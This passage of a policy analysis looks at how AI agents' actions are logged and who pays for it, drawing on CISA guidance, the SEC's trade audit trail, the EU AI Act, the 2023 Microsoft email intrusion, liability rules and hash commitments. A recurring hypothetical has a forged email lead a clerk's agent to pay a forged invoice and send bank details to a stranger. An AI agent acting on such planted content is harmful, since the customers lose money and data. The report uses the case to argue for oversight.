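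CISA's guide puts more weight on using records than on collecting them. According to Help Net Security's *CISA's logging guidance works beyond government*, the guide warns that a connected source can still be useless if its data arrives late, lacks key details or has been reduced to a summary. It also warns against sending everything to a single analysis platform, which becomes expensive as volumes grow. Instead, it advises agencies to decide which records need fast search, which can move to cheaper storage, and which need protection from alteration because they may serve as evidence.

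The guide, which M-26-14 requires agencies to follow, also covers AI agents. Barmettler reports that agencies should log user prompts, system prompts, model outputs, and agents' decisions and actions. This is much more than OpenTelemetry records by default, which leaves the text out. If a forged email led a government clerk's agent to pay a forged invoice, such a log would contain the account number that the agent sent to the bank. But Barmettler's list doesn't mention the results that tools return, which would include the email, so an agency that followed the list literally could log the agent's decision to pay without the text that caused it.

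The eleven tasks in the memo wouldn't fill that gap, because they mainly concern intruders. The agent would have used its own account and normal permissions, so nothing in the sequence would look like an attack.

### The trade log that cost more than planned

US financial regulators have gone much further than OMB. In the "flash crash" of May 2010, American share prices plunged and recovered within minutes, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) needed months to work out what had happened from scattered records. In 2012 it adopted Rule 613, which required the stock exchanges to build a single database of every order, change, cancellation and trade in US stocks and options. This database, the Consolidated Audit Trail, links each step of an order across brokers and exchanges, much as a trace links the events of an agent's run. Rule 613 required the records to stay searchable for at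 least five years.

In their 2016 plan, the exchanges expected to spend $37.5 million to $65 million building the database and $36.5 million to $55 million a year running it. By 2024 the annual budget was close to $250 million, more than four times the top of that range. Brokers also pay their own reporting costs. The SEC estimated in 2016 that the whole industry would spend about $1.7 billion a year on reporting, so the central database accounts for a fairly small part of the total.

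The number of events explains much of the overrun. Planners expected about 58 billion records a day, and the database now takes in several hundred billion. If it takes in 400 billion on each of 252 trading days, $250 million a year comes to about $2.50 per million events, compared with about $3.80 implied by the plan's upper estimate. On these rough figures, each event cost less to record than the planners had expected, but the rule covered every event and nobody could limit how many there would be. Trading programs place and cancel orders in enormous numbers, and each cancellation adds another record.

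Exchanges and brokers have argued for years over who should pay. In 2023 the SEC approved a formula that split the cost for each trade equally among the buyer's broker, the seller's broker and the exchange. But it let exchanges pass their third on to brokers, so brokers could end up paying for everything. In July 2025 a federal appeals court threw out the formula, finding that the SEC had not justified letting exchanges pass on the whole cost and had relied on an outdated economic analysis.

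The SEC has also reduced what the database must contain. In February 2025 it stopped requiring brokers to report the names, addresses and birth years of most individual investors, mainly to protect those investors if the data leaked. Later that year it relaxed some processing requirements to save money.

On November 20, 2026, the SEC proposed to rescind Rule 613 altogether (Newsroom America, *SEC Proposes Rescinding Rule 613 to Restructure Consolidated Audit Trail*, 2026). Two industry bodies, SIFMA and FINRA, had called for new funding and oversight (Lyudvig, *SEC Eyes Direct Control of Consolidated Audit Trail*, 2026). Under the proposal, the SEC would take over the database from the 29 exchanges and associations now responsible for it, and Congress would fund it (Legis1, *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data*, 2026). Exchanges and brokers would still report substantially the same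 data. The public can comment until January 25, 2027.

Randall (2026), in *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs*, presents the plan as a way to save money. It would save exchanges and brokers money by moving the cost to taxpayers, but the total cost would fall only if the SEC ran the database more cheaply or stored less in it. Firms that submit large numbers of orders would no longer help pay to store them. Congress could shrink the database by cutting its budget, without changing the rules on what firms must report.

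### The EU's rule for high-risk AI

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is the broadest law that specifically requires logs from AI systems. It divides this duty between the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses the system at work.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires providers to build "high-risk" systems so that they automatically record events throughout their lifetime. The records must help people identify risks, follow the system's performance after its sale and monitor its operation. Providers (under Article 19) and deployers (under Article 26(6)) must keep these logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months, unless other EU or national law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. Breaking these rules can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher,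 with lower limits for small firms.

The Act is vague about what an event is. It lists the required contents of a record only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical traits. Those systems must record when each use began and ended, which database they searched, the input that produced a match, and who verified the result. For other systems, a provider could argue that times, tool names and error codes are enough. A deployer could then keep every record the law requires and still lack the text that would show why an agent rejected a job applicant.

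Both duties also apply only "to the extent such logs are under their control". A provider may control no logs if its software runs on customers' own machines, and a deployer may control none if it uses a hosted service without access to its records. This limit is reasonable, since a firm can't keep logs it doesn't have. But it gives a firm that fears what is in its records a reason to arrange its contracts so that somebody else holds them.

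Most agents fall outside these articles. High-risk systems include safety components of regulated products, such as machinery and medical devices, and systems used in listed areas such as hiring, education, credit scoring, public benefits and policing. The articles therefore cover an agent that ranks job applicants, but not the clerk's payment agent, a coding agent or a personal assistant that sends email. Even in the listed areas, a system can be exempt if it performs only a narrow procedural task or prepares material for a human decision, as long as it doesn't profile people. The provider itself assesses whether the exemption applies.

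Logging duties depend more on what an agent is used for than on which product it is. A company that uses a general-purpose agent to screen job applicants can become the provider of a high-risk system and take on the provider's duties. It would need to realize this before it starts screening, because it can't recreate missing logs afterward.

The Act covers areas where *E*, the harm to outsiders in the recording rule, is likely to be large. Someone who wrongly loses a job or is wrongly denied a loan bears most of the harm, and the firm has little reason to keep the evidence. But the harm from the emails in the earlier example also falls mainly on outsiders, and the Act wouldn't require records of them because sending email isn't one of its listed areas.

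These duties were due to begin on August 2, 2026, for the listed areas and a year later for regulated products. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, partly because the technical standards weren't ready. It wanted to tie the start to the availability of those standards, but lawmakers preferred fixed dates and amended the law to start the duties on December 2, 2027, for the listed areas and on August 2, 2028, for products. As of December 2026, no firm has to keep an agent's logs under these articles. Systems already on the market when the duties begin are generally exempt until their design changes significantly.

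### Six months and 180 days

LangSmith's longest retention period, 180 days, is slightly too short to meet a six-month minimum. Under EU rules, a period of months ends on the same date of the final month. Six months from September 1 is 181 days in an ordinary year, and six months from March 1 is 184. A firm that relied on a 180-day limit would delete every record one to four days early.

The same small gap can appear in the US. According to CISA, Microsoft raised the default retention of its audit logs from 90 to 180 days when it gave all federal agencies access to logs it had previously charged for. An agency that kept the default would fall just short of the six months in M-26-14.

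The lost days barely affect what an investigator can find. With an average delay of 183 days, people discover 62.6% of harms within 180 days and 63.4% within 184. But the firm would break the rule for every record it held, and its staff might not notice, because the setting looks right. The firm could fix the problem by exporting the records before they expire. A regulator would probably worry more about a customer that had kept LangSmith's ordinary 14-day retention.

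### What compliance costs

The best-known estimates of the AI Act's cost come from *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence in Europe* (Renda and colleagues, 2021), written for the European Commission. For a high-risk system that cost €170,000 to develop, Renda and colleagues estimated that documentation and record-keeping would cost €4,390, out of €29,277 for all the requirements they examined. A firm without a quality management system would also have to spend €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up and about €71,400 a year to maintain it.

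These costs are almost entirely fixed. They cover staff who write documents, design procedures and set up the recording, however many times the system runs. The study came out before firms used agents widely, so it couldn't include the cost of storing thousands of events per run.

Logging prices make it possible to add that cost. Ingesting a 1 MB run on AWS and storing it for six months costs about $0.00054, while an extended trace on LangSmith costs $0.0075. The table compares these amounts with the record-keeping estimate of roughly $5,000.

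| Runs per year | Fixed record-keeping cost | Recording at AWS | Recording at LangSmith |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12,000 | $5,000 | $6 | $90 |
| 1 million | $5,000 | $540 | $7,500 |
| 12 million | $5,000 | $6,500 | $90,000 |

A small firm would pay almost nothing to store the records. Its main cost would be paperwork, which costs about the same whether an agent runs a thousand times a month or a million. A shorter retention period would hardly help it, but a standard template or software that produced compliant logs by default could help a lot. For a large firm on an expensive service, the cost per run matters more, so a rule that covered fewer events or allowed cheaper storage would help considerably.

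Neither column includes the cost of reading the logs. Deployers must monitor how a high-risk system operates and assign trained people to oversee it, but the Act doesn't specify how many records they must read. Having a person spend five minutes on each of 12,000 runs would cost $60,000, twelve times the fixed cost. The law therefore raises the share of runs that firms record and keep much more than the share that anyone reviews.

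### Why some duties last longer than others

Of these duties, only the trade log has led to near-complete recording. One advantage it had over most agent logs is that someone else usually reports the other half of the event. If a broker reports sending an order and the exchange has no record of receiving it, the mismatch shows that a report is missing or wrong. An agency that failed to log an old server under M-21-31 created no such mismatch.

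The bank's list of payments could be used to check an agent's payment records, as the outside auditor did in the earlier example, but emails and file reads are harder to check from outside. A recording duty would therefore be easiest to enforce for payments, which the company already has good reason to record, and harder to enforce for the emails and file reads it would prefer to drop.

Funding also has to be available when the duty to keep logs begins. Federal agencies received an order with a two-year deadline and then had to look for funding. The exchanges could raise money from trades, and although the courts rejected one version of this arrangement, the database kept running during the dispute. This difference probably mattered more than the size of the bill, since the trade log costs far more per year than the 70-terabyte agency's extra ingestion.

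A duty to record every event becomes more expensive as activity grows, as the exchanges discovered. Agents could cause the same growth, because a firm can multiply its agent runs within a month without hiring anyone. M-26-14's list of questions is one way to limit the cost, since an agency can drop records that don't help answer any of them. But the questions were written with intruders in mind, and an agency that logs only what the list requires may lack the records it needs when an agent with valid permissions does something harmful.

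These cases differ in too many ways to show which factor matters most. The federal deadlines in the coming months will provide a cleaner comparison, because many of the same agencies will face a logging rule again, this time with partial credit and shorter retention. If they do much better than in 2023, the old scoring and storage requirements were probably a large part of the problem. To find out whether oversight also improved, GAO would have to look at the equipment that agencies can leave out under the new percentages.

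## Policies that change the price of records or who pays

A government can change how much firms pay to keep records, or how much they lose by not having them, instead of ordering firms to keep them. Each policy can be roughly tested on the clerk's company. A reviewed record costs the company $0.10, and its value to the company is $0.25 for a payment, $0.01 for an email and $0.0005 for a file read. The main loss is the email records, which cost the company more than they are worth to it, though each would be worth $0.21 to society. The company could also store a record and open it only after a complaint. That costs about $0.001 at AWS's prices, and for an email it is worth $0.002 to the company and $0.042 to society.

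### The log that Microsoft sold separately

In May and June 2023, intruders read email at 22 organizations that used Microsoft's cloud service. They got into the mailboxes of the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China, and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The fullest account is the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and industry experts that the US government set up to study major incidents. Microsoft calls the intruders Storm-0558, and investigators link them to the Chinese government. The intruders had obtained a key that Microsoft created in 2016 to sign login tokens, and a flaw in Microsoft's software let them use it to enter business and government accounts.

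The forged tokens made the intruders look like legitimate users. The State Department noticed them in mid-June because it had a log called MailItemsAccessed, which records when a person or program opens items in a mailbox. Its security staff had written an alert, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", to flag when a program that didn't normally read the department's mail did so. CISA and the FBI wrote in *Enhanced Monitoring to Detect APT Activity Targeting Outlook Online* (2023) that they knew of no other log that would have revealed the intrusion.

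Microsoft sold its email-access log only to customers with a premium license. The State Department had that license, but few if any of the other victims did. Microsoft told the Commerce Department on June 23 that intruders had been in the department's email, and Microsoft turned on the log for it. The log could show only what happened from then on, because Microsoft had not collected those records for customers without the license. The 2021 federal order already required agencies to keep Microsoft's audit logs for 30 months, but Commerce had not had an email-access log to keep.

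British victims didn't have the log either, so the UK's National Cyber Security Centre struggled to verify what Microsoft told it about earlier activity. The centre spent the first two days of its investigation collecting victims' phones and other devices because of a theory that turned out to be wrong.

Microsoft also lacked the logs to determine how or when the group stole the key, according to the Cyber Safety Review Board. The board recommended that cloud providers log all access to such keys and keep those logs for at least two years after a key expires.

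On July 19, 2023, eight days after it disclosed the intrusion, Microsoft announced that it would open more logs to standard customers at no additional cost. According to Microsoft's *Expanding cloud logging to give customers deeper security visibility*, these customers would get detailed records of email access and more than 30 other types of record previously reserved for premium customers. The default retention period would double from 90 to 180 days. The extra types of record would have helped much more than the extra days, since the State Department noticed the intrusion about a month after it began, within the original 90 days.

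Microsoft had planned to start releasing the logs in September 2023, but federal agencies outside a pilot group got them in early 2024, and customers in the rest of the world waited longer. According to Help Net Security's *Microsoft begins broadening free cloud logging capabilities*, customers also had to turn on two of the logs themselves, both of which record users' searches. Microsoft still kept premium customers' logs longer, for one year according to Redmondmag's *Microsoft Concurs with CISA, Expands Audit Capabilities in Purview Product*. Directions on Microsoft (2023) pointed out that Microsoft had not made log data free for all business customers.

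### The principle of no extra charge

CISA had objected to these charges before the intrusion. Over the years, it had identified several logs that were critical for detecting attacks but cost extra on Microsoft's basic enterprise license. CISA wrote that all technology providers should supply "high-quality audit logs to customers at no extra charge or additional configuration". The guidance compares built-in security to the seatbelts that come with every new car, according to IT Brew (2023). Bob Lord, an adviser at the agency, said in a 2022 speech quoted by Redmondmag that security features are customer rights, not luxury goods.

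The Cyber Safety Review Board agreed, and recommended that cloud providers log all access to customers' business data and keep those logs for at least six months at no extra charge. CISA and the FBI's *Product Security Bad Practices* (2025) repeats the six-month minimum for cloud products used in critical infrastructure, but the guidance is voluntary. CISA had been working with Microsoft for more than a year before the July 2023 announcement. Public embarrassment over the intrusion may have influenced Microsoft at least as much as the principle did.

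The usual objection is that the seller will recover the cost elsewhere. In July 2026, Microsoft raised the price of its standard enterprise suite from $36 to $39 per user per month and its premium suite from $57 to $60 (Microsoft, 2026). It had announced the increase alongside a list of new features that included security tools but not audit logs (Microsoft, 2025), and the increase came three years after the change in logging. The increase shows that Microsoft bundles security features into more expensive suites, but not that free logs raised the price.

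Bundling logs into the base price would affect what customers record even if the price rose enough to cover the full cost of the logs. At 2026 list prices, an organization with 10,000 employees pays about $2.5 million a year more for the premium suite than for the standard one. If it wants the premium suite only for the logs, it can save that money by doing without them. Raising the base price by $3 per user a month would add a fixed cost of $360,000 a year, which the organization couldn't reduce by recording less. Customers who never look at their logs would have to pay the increase too.

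A seller that can't charge for records also has a reason to supply as few as possible. The principle therefore needs a minimum list of events and a minimum retention period, both of which the board recommended. The principle fits some sellers better than others. OpenAI or Anthropic could include logs in the price of a hosted agent, but LangSmith's main product is the log itself, so it would be unreasonable to expect LangChain to give it away.

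### What free logs bring back

Free logging would not be enough to make the clerk's company keep and review its email records. Each reviewed record is worth $0.01 to the company but costs $0.10, nearly all of which pays for a model to read the run. The company would keep and review the records if the total cost of each fell to $0.005.

Free logs affect which records the company stores for later. LangSmith charges $0.005 per trace, which is more than the $0.002 an email's record is worth to the company. If storage were free, the company would keep the record, because the only remaining cost would be the expected $0.0005 for opening it after a complaint. It would also keep records of file reads, even if it didn't realize that they help explain bad payments. A company that already uses a cheap service such as AWS would gain very little.

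Microsoft's customers also had trouble reading their logs. The board heard that few organizations analyzed the email-access log in detail, even among those that had it, and that smaller organizations would find this difficult. The State Department's alert drew on three years of experience with unusual mailbox access and had produced false alarms before. In January 2025, CISA published a guide to using the newly available logs. In the coverage formula, free logs raise the share of actions recorded and may raise the share of records that survive, but the share of records that anyone reads still depends on staff.

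### Penalties for losing evidence

Courts can also penalize a party for not having a record. In US federal courts, Rule 37(e) covers electronic evidence that a party should have preserved for a current or expected lawsuit. The rule applies if the party lost the evidence by failing to take reasonable steps to preserve it, and the evidence cannot be restored or replaced.

If the loss harms the other side's case, the judge can order whatever is necessary to repair that harm, but no more. The judge can impose harsher measures only after finding that the party that lost the evidence intended to deprive the other side of it. *FRCP & E-Discovery*, a guide from the legal software company Exterro, lists these measures: the judge may presume that the lost information was unfavorable, tell the jury that it may or must presume so, or decide the case against the party that lost it.

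Carelessness isn't enough for those measures. In *Fowler v. Tenth Planet, Inc*, the U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland wrote that even gross negligence would not suffice. Several federal appeals courts used to let juries assume that evidence a party had lost through negligence would have hurt that party's case, according to the law journal article *Rule 37(e)* (2015). The rule's drafters ended this for electronic evidence because fear of severe penalties had led companies to spend too much on keeping data, according to the official note reproduced by e-Discovery Team. Allman (2024) describes the result as a single national standard that requires "specific intent".

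The rule does little for the email records in the example. If the clerk's company never recorded its agent's emails, it has lost no records. If it deletes every trace after 14 days and customers take an average of 60 days to discover a loss, about 79% of the relevant records disappear before anyone complains. The company may have had no reason to expect a lawsuit when it deleted them. The rule protects the other 21% as long as those customers complain promptly. A company that fears its own records can therefore reduce its risk by deleting them early and automatically, though deleting them after a complaint would be dangerous.

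### The EU's new rules on proof

The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive applies to products that go on the market after December 9, 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product and makes manufacturers liable for harm from defects even if they were not at fault. An injured person still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier.

Once the claimant presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence it holds. If the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court also presumes a defect if the product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the kind of harm the claimant suffered. The directive's preamble gives the example of a product that lacks the logging equipment the law requires. If technical complexity makes it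 excessively difficult to prove a defect, a causal link or both, the court can presume each one that the claimant shows is likely. The manufacturer can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

A manufacturer can't disclose a log it never made, so the presumption for refusing disclosure doesn't encourage logging. The presumption for missing logging equipment does, but only where another law requires that equipment, and the EU AI Act's logging duties for high-risk systems don't begin until December 2027. Until then, the presumption for excessively difficult cases may be the most useful of the three to someone harmed by an agent that left no records.

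The directive would probably not cover the customer whose bank details the clerk's agent sent to a stranger. It provides compensation for death, injury, property damage and the loss of personal data files, but not for purely financial losses such as the customer's $4,000. A claim under it would also be against the agent's maker, not the clerk's company, which only uses the agent. The European Commission had proposed a separate AI Liability Directive with rules on disclosure and proof for fault-based claims, including some against companies that use AI, but withdrew it in 2025.

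### Paying for the customer's loss

If a court always made the clerk's company pay its customers' full $4,000 loss from a harmful email, a reviewed email record would be worth $0.21 to the company, more than the $0.10 it costs. The table assumes that one email in 10,000 is harmful, that each harmful email also loses the company $200 of its own, and that a reviewed record halves the damage. In practice, the record may be what proves the customer's case.

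| Chance that the company pays, without a record | Chance that it pays, with a record | Expected loss per email, without a record | Expected loss per email, with a record | Worth of the record to the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | $0.06 | $0.03 | $0.03 |
| 10% | 50% | $0.06 | $0.11 | −$0.05 |
| 50% | 50% | $0.22 | $0.11 | $0.11 |
| 100% | 100% | $0.42 | $0.21 | $0.21 |

If keeping a record raises the company's chance of having to pay from 10% to 50%, the company is better off without the record, even though reviewing it prevents half the damage. A presumption against companies without records removes that advantage. If the presumption raises their chance of paying to 50% as well, the record is worth $0.11, just above its cost.

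But it would be slightly cheaper for the company to store its email records and open them only after complaints. At the 50% rate, this would cost $0.199 per email, including the remaining losses, compared with $0.21 for reviewing every record. Reviewing every record becomes cheaper only when the company expects to pay for more than about 57% of its customers' losses. A presumption can therefore be enough to make the company keep its records, but much stronger liability is needed to make it review them all.

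A presumption also affects only disputes that customers start. If nine out of ten customers never learn why they lost money, the company can expect to pay at most 10% of customers' losses, whatever the courts presume about missing records. A strong presumption would also lead firms to keep large amounts of useless data to protect themselves, which is the problem Rule 37(e) was meant to solve. Limiting the presumption to particular events, such as messages that contain bank details, would reduce that waste.

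### Why an insurer may not look

*Insuring the Fallback* (Bauer, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that an insurer covering a company against its customers' claims will check the logs, even though the insurer bears the losses. The paper models firms that use AI for professional work, such as radiology or translation. Only some of them have kept staff skilled enough to catch the AI's mistakes. A firm with such staff can prove its quality by promising to pay damages for mistakes, because it expects to make fewer of them. An insurer covers part of those damages and can pay for an audit of the firm's skill.

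Suppose an insurer expects to pay out $100 on a skilled firm and $300 on an unskilled one, and half of all firms are skilled. If it can't tell them apart, it charges every firm the average of $200 plus a 25% margin, or $250. But only skilled firms make the promise, so it collects $250 from each and expects to pay out $100. An audit that revealed a firm's skill would reduce the premium to $125 and the insurer's gain from $150 to $25. If the insurer already charged skilled firms $125, it would learn nothing useful from the audit. The insurer gains nothing from the audit in either case, so it wouldn't buy one on its own, however cheap it was.

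The lower premium only moves money from the insurer to the firm, but the audit creates value by making the firm's promise believable for a wider range of jobs, which benefits the firm and its clients. Bauer therefore recommends a disclosure or documentation standard, so that firms could pay insurers for a recognized audit. In the paper's illustrative scenario, the best audit precision for everyone is only 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the insurer's choice of zero is close to it. Bauer stresses that the scenario's values are not estimates.

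The result applies only partly to agent logs. In this part of the model, the audit reveals the firm's existing skill but doesn't prevent losses, whereas reviewing an agent's emails can prevent some. Suppose an insurer covers the customers' $4,000 losses and every victim makes a claim. A million emails would then cost it $400,000 in claims. Reviewing them all would cost $100,000 and save $200,000, so the insurer would gain from requiring reviews, or even from paying for them. If only one victim in ten made a claim, reviews would save $20,000, and the insurer would have no reason to want them.

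Insurance can cancel the effect of liability if its terms don't depend on the company's logs. Once the insurer covers the $4,000, the company stands to lose only its own $200, and a reviewed email record is again worth $0.01 to it. Bauer finds a similar effect in the model, where passing more of the promise to an insurer reduces a firm's reward for keeping skilled staff. To prevent this, the insurer has to tie the premium or the right to claim to the company's logs. It also has to be able to check those logs, preferably with a different model from the one that runs the agent, so that both are less likely to miss the same problems.

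In 2026, some insurers were offering AI liability coverage with limits of tens of millions of dollars, while general liability policies began in January to include clauses excluding generative AI. A company with such an exclusion bears its own losses, so it has more reason to watch its agents, but it may be unable to compensate its customers.

### Records that someone else holds

Tax authorities have long dealt with people who control their own records. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) estimates that, for 2014 to 2016, how much income people failed to report depended heavily on whether anyone else reported the same income.

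| What others report to the IRS | Examples | Share of income misreported |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly everything, with tax withheld | wages | 1% |
| Nearly everything, no tax withheld | interest, dividends | 6% |
| Some information | capital gains, partnership income | 15% |
| Little or nothing | income from small businesses and rent | 55% |

People who run small businesses may differ from employees in other ways, so these figures alone don't show that reporting causes honesty. To examine the question, Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011), in *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, ran an experiment with the Danish tax authority, which thoroughly audited a random half of more than 40,000 taxpayers. The auditors found evasion on about 0.3% of the income that employers, banks and others had reported, but on roughly 40% of the income that only taxpayers reported. The type of income explained much more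 of the evasion than personal characteristics such as age and sex did.

The next year, the authority sent letters to a random selection of taxpayers, warning them of a possible audit. The letters raised the income that people reported themselves but had no clear effect on the income that others reported for them, where there was little evasion left to correct. The experiment randomized the audits and the letters but not the reporting, so it can't fully separate the effect of reporting from other differences between types of income. The auditors probably also missed some cash income, so the real gap may be larger.

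Agents leave outside records of some actions but not others.

| Agent's action | Who else has a record | What it would show |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | the bank, the recipient | amount, account and time |
| Email to an outsider | the recipient and their email provider | the full message |
| Purchase on a website | the seller | the order and delivery address |
| Call to a hosted tool | the tool's provider | the request, if the provider logs it |
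| File read or database change on the company's own machines | usually nobody | nothing |

Third-party records are best for payments. They could also help with emails, because the recipient has a copy that the company can't delete. But nobody collects those copies or compares them with the company's log. Tax authorities, by contrast, receive standard forms from employers and banks with each taxpayer's identification number. An equivalent system for agents would need to label each message with the agent and the company responsible. Sending every email to a government office would seriously invade people's privacy, so it would be better if, when someone disputes a message, the recipient's provider confirmed only that it existed.

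Outside records are also incomplete. The bank can show that $5,000 went to a new account but not that a forged email supplied the account number. The agent's reading of that email would explain the payment, but nobody else has a record of it unless an outside provider hosts the mailbox and logs access to it, as Microsoft does for some customers.

People may also shift their cheating to items that no third party reports. *Dodging the Taxman* (Carrillo, Pomeranz and Singhal, 2017) studied firms in Ecuador after the tax authority told them that third parties had reported more revenue for them than they had declared. For every extra dollar of revenue the firms then declared, they also declared 96 cents more in costs, which were harder to check. Similarly, if regulators checked only agents' payments against bank records, a company could produce a perfect payment log while neglecting its other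 records.

### Cheap proof that a log is intact

A hash commitment lets an outsider who receives a log check whether the company has changed it or removed anything. The company shares only the log's hash beforehand, which is the fingerprint from the earlier example of an outside auditor. A hash made with the widely used SHA-256 method is 32 bytes, however long the file is, and nobody knows a practical way to find a second file with the same hash.

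The clerk's company could use hashes in five steps:

1. The software numbers each record in order and adds a long random number to it. Without the random number, an outsider could guess short contents, such as an account number, by hashing every possibility.
2. It computes the hash of each record.
3. It joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, then pairs up the results and repeats the process until one hash is left. Computer scientists call this structure a Merkle tree and the last hash its root.
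4. At the end of every hour, the company sends the root and the number of records to an outsider, such as an auditor.
5. If there is a dispute, the company hands over the record and the few other hashes needed to recompute the root. The auditor checks that the result matches the root it received earlier.

The proof in the last step takes 10 hashes (320 bytes) for a tree of 1,000 records and 20 hashes (640 bytes) for a million. An ordinary processor can hash a 1 MB trace in a few milliseconds. The auditor stores only a few dozen bytes an hour and can't learn what the agent read. Setting up the system costs more than running it, so a standard tool could make it cheap even for small firms.

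The method also protects the company from intruders who try to hide what they did. CISA's 2026 logging guide warns that an attacker who gets into the logging system can corrupt evidence, according to Help Net Security. With hash commitments, the attacker could still destroy records but couldn't change old ones undetected.

A hash can't restore a deleted record, because 32 bytes can't contain the text of an email. It shows only that record number 417 once existed and that the company can no longer produce it. That could still matter in court, since the company could not claim that it had never made the record. The hash would not show whether the company should have kept the record, and privacy law may have required the company to delete it.

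A hash also cannot show that the record was true. If the software recorded the wrong account number, or someone changed the number before the hourly commitment, the hash will match the false record. An action that the software never recorded has no hash and leaves no gap in the numbering. "Complete" here means only that the company still has everything it entered in the log.

One way to deal with unrecorded actions is to make actions fail unless they are recorded. Website security already works this way. A website proves its identity with a certificate, and since 2018 Google's Chrome browser has rejected new certificates that don't come with receipts from public logs. An issuer can still create a certificate secretly, but Chrome will warn users who visit a site that uses it. A bank could similarly refuse an agent's payment unless it came with a receipt from an independent logging service.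 Email providers could do this for messages from agents, but they would first have to identify those messages. For a file on a company's own machine, the company would control the check and could remove it.

### Comparing the policies

The table compares these policies with the legal minimums and random outside checks described earlier. It separates the three ways a record can be missing when someone needs it.

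| Policy | Records never made | Records deleted too soon | Records nobody reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free logs | brings back emails and file reads where price was the obstacle | helps up to the free retention period | no effect |
| Penalties for lost evidence, as in Rule 37(e) | no effect, and may encourage firms to record less | protects records once a firm expects a lawsuit | no effect |
| Presumption against firms without records | brings back emails if enough customers complain | gives firms a reason to keep emails until customers are likely to complain | little effect |
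| Liability for customers' losses | brings back emails, but can backfire if the record is the main proof | same as for records never made | brings back emails if the firm expects to pay for more than about 57% of losses |
| Insurance that ignores logs | weakens the effect of liability | weakens the effect of liability | weakens the effect of liability |
| Insurance that requires logs | brings back emails if victims make claims | depends on the policy's terms | brings back emails if reviews save the insurer more than they cost |
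| Records held by others | reveals missing payments, and missing emails if recipients' copies are available | the other party's copy may survive | no effect |
| Hash commitments | no effect, unless banks or other services require a receipt | reveals the deletion but can't restore the record | no effect |
| Legal minimums | brings back whatever events the law lists | guarantees the minimum period if firms comply | little effect |
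| Random selection by an outsider | reveals gaps if the outsider has an independent list of actions | reveals missing traces | pays for reading a small sample |
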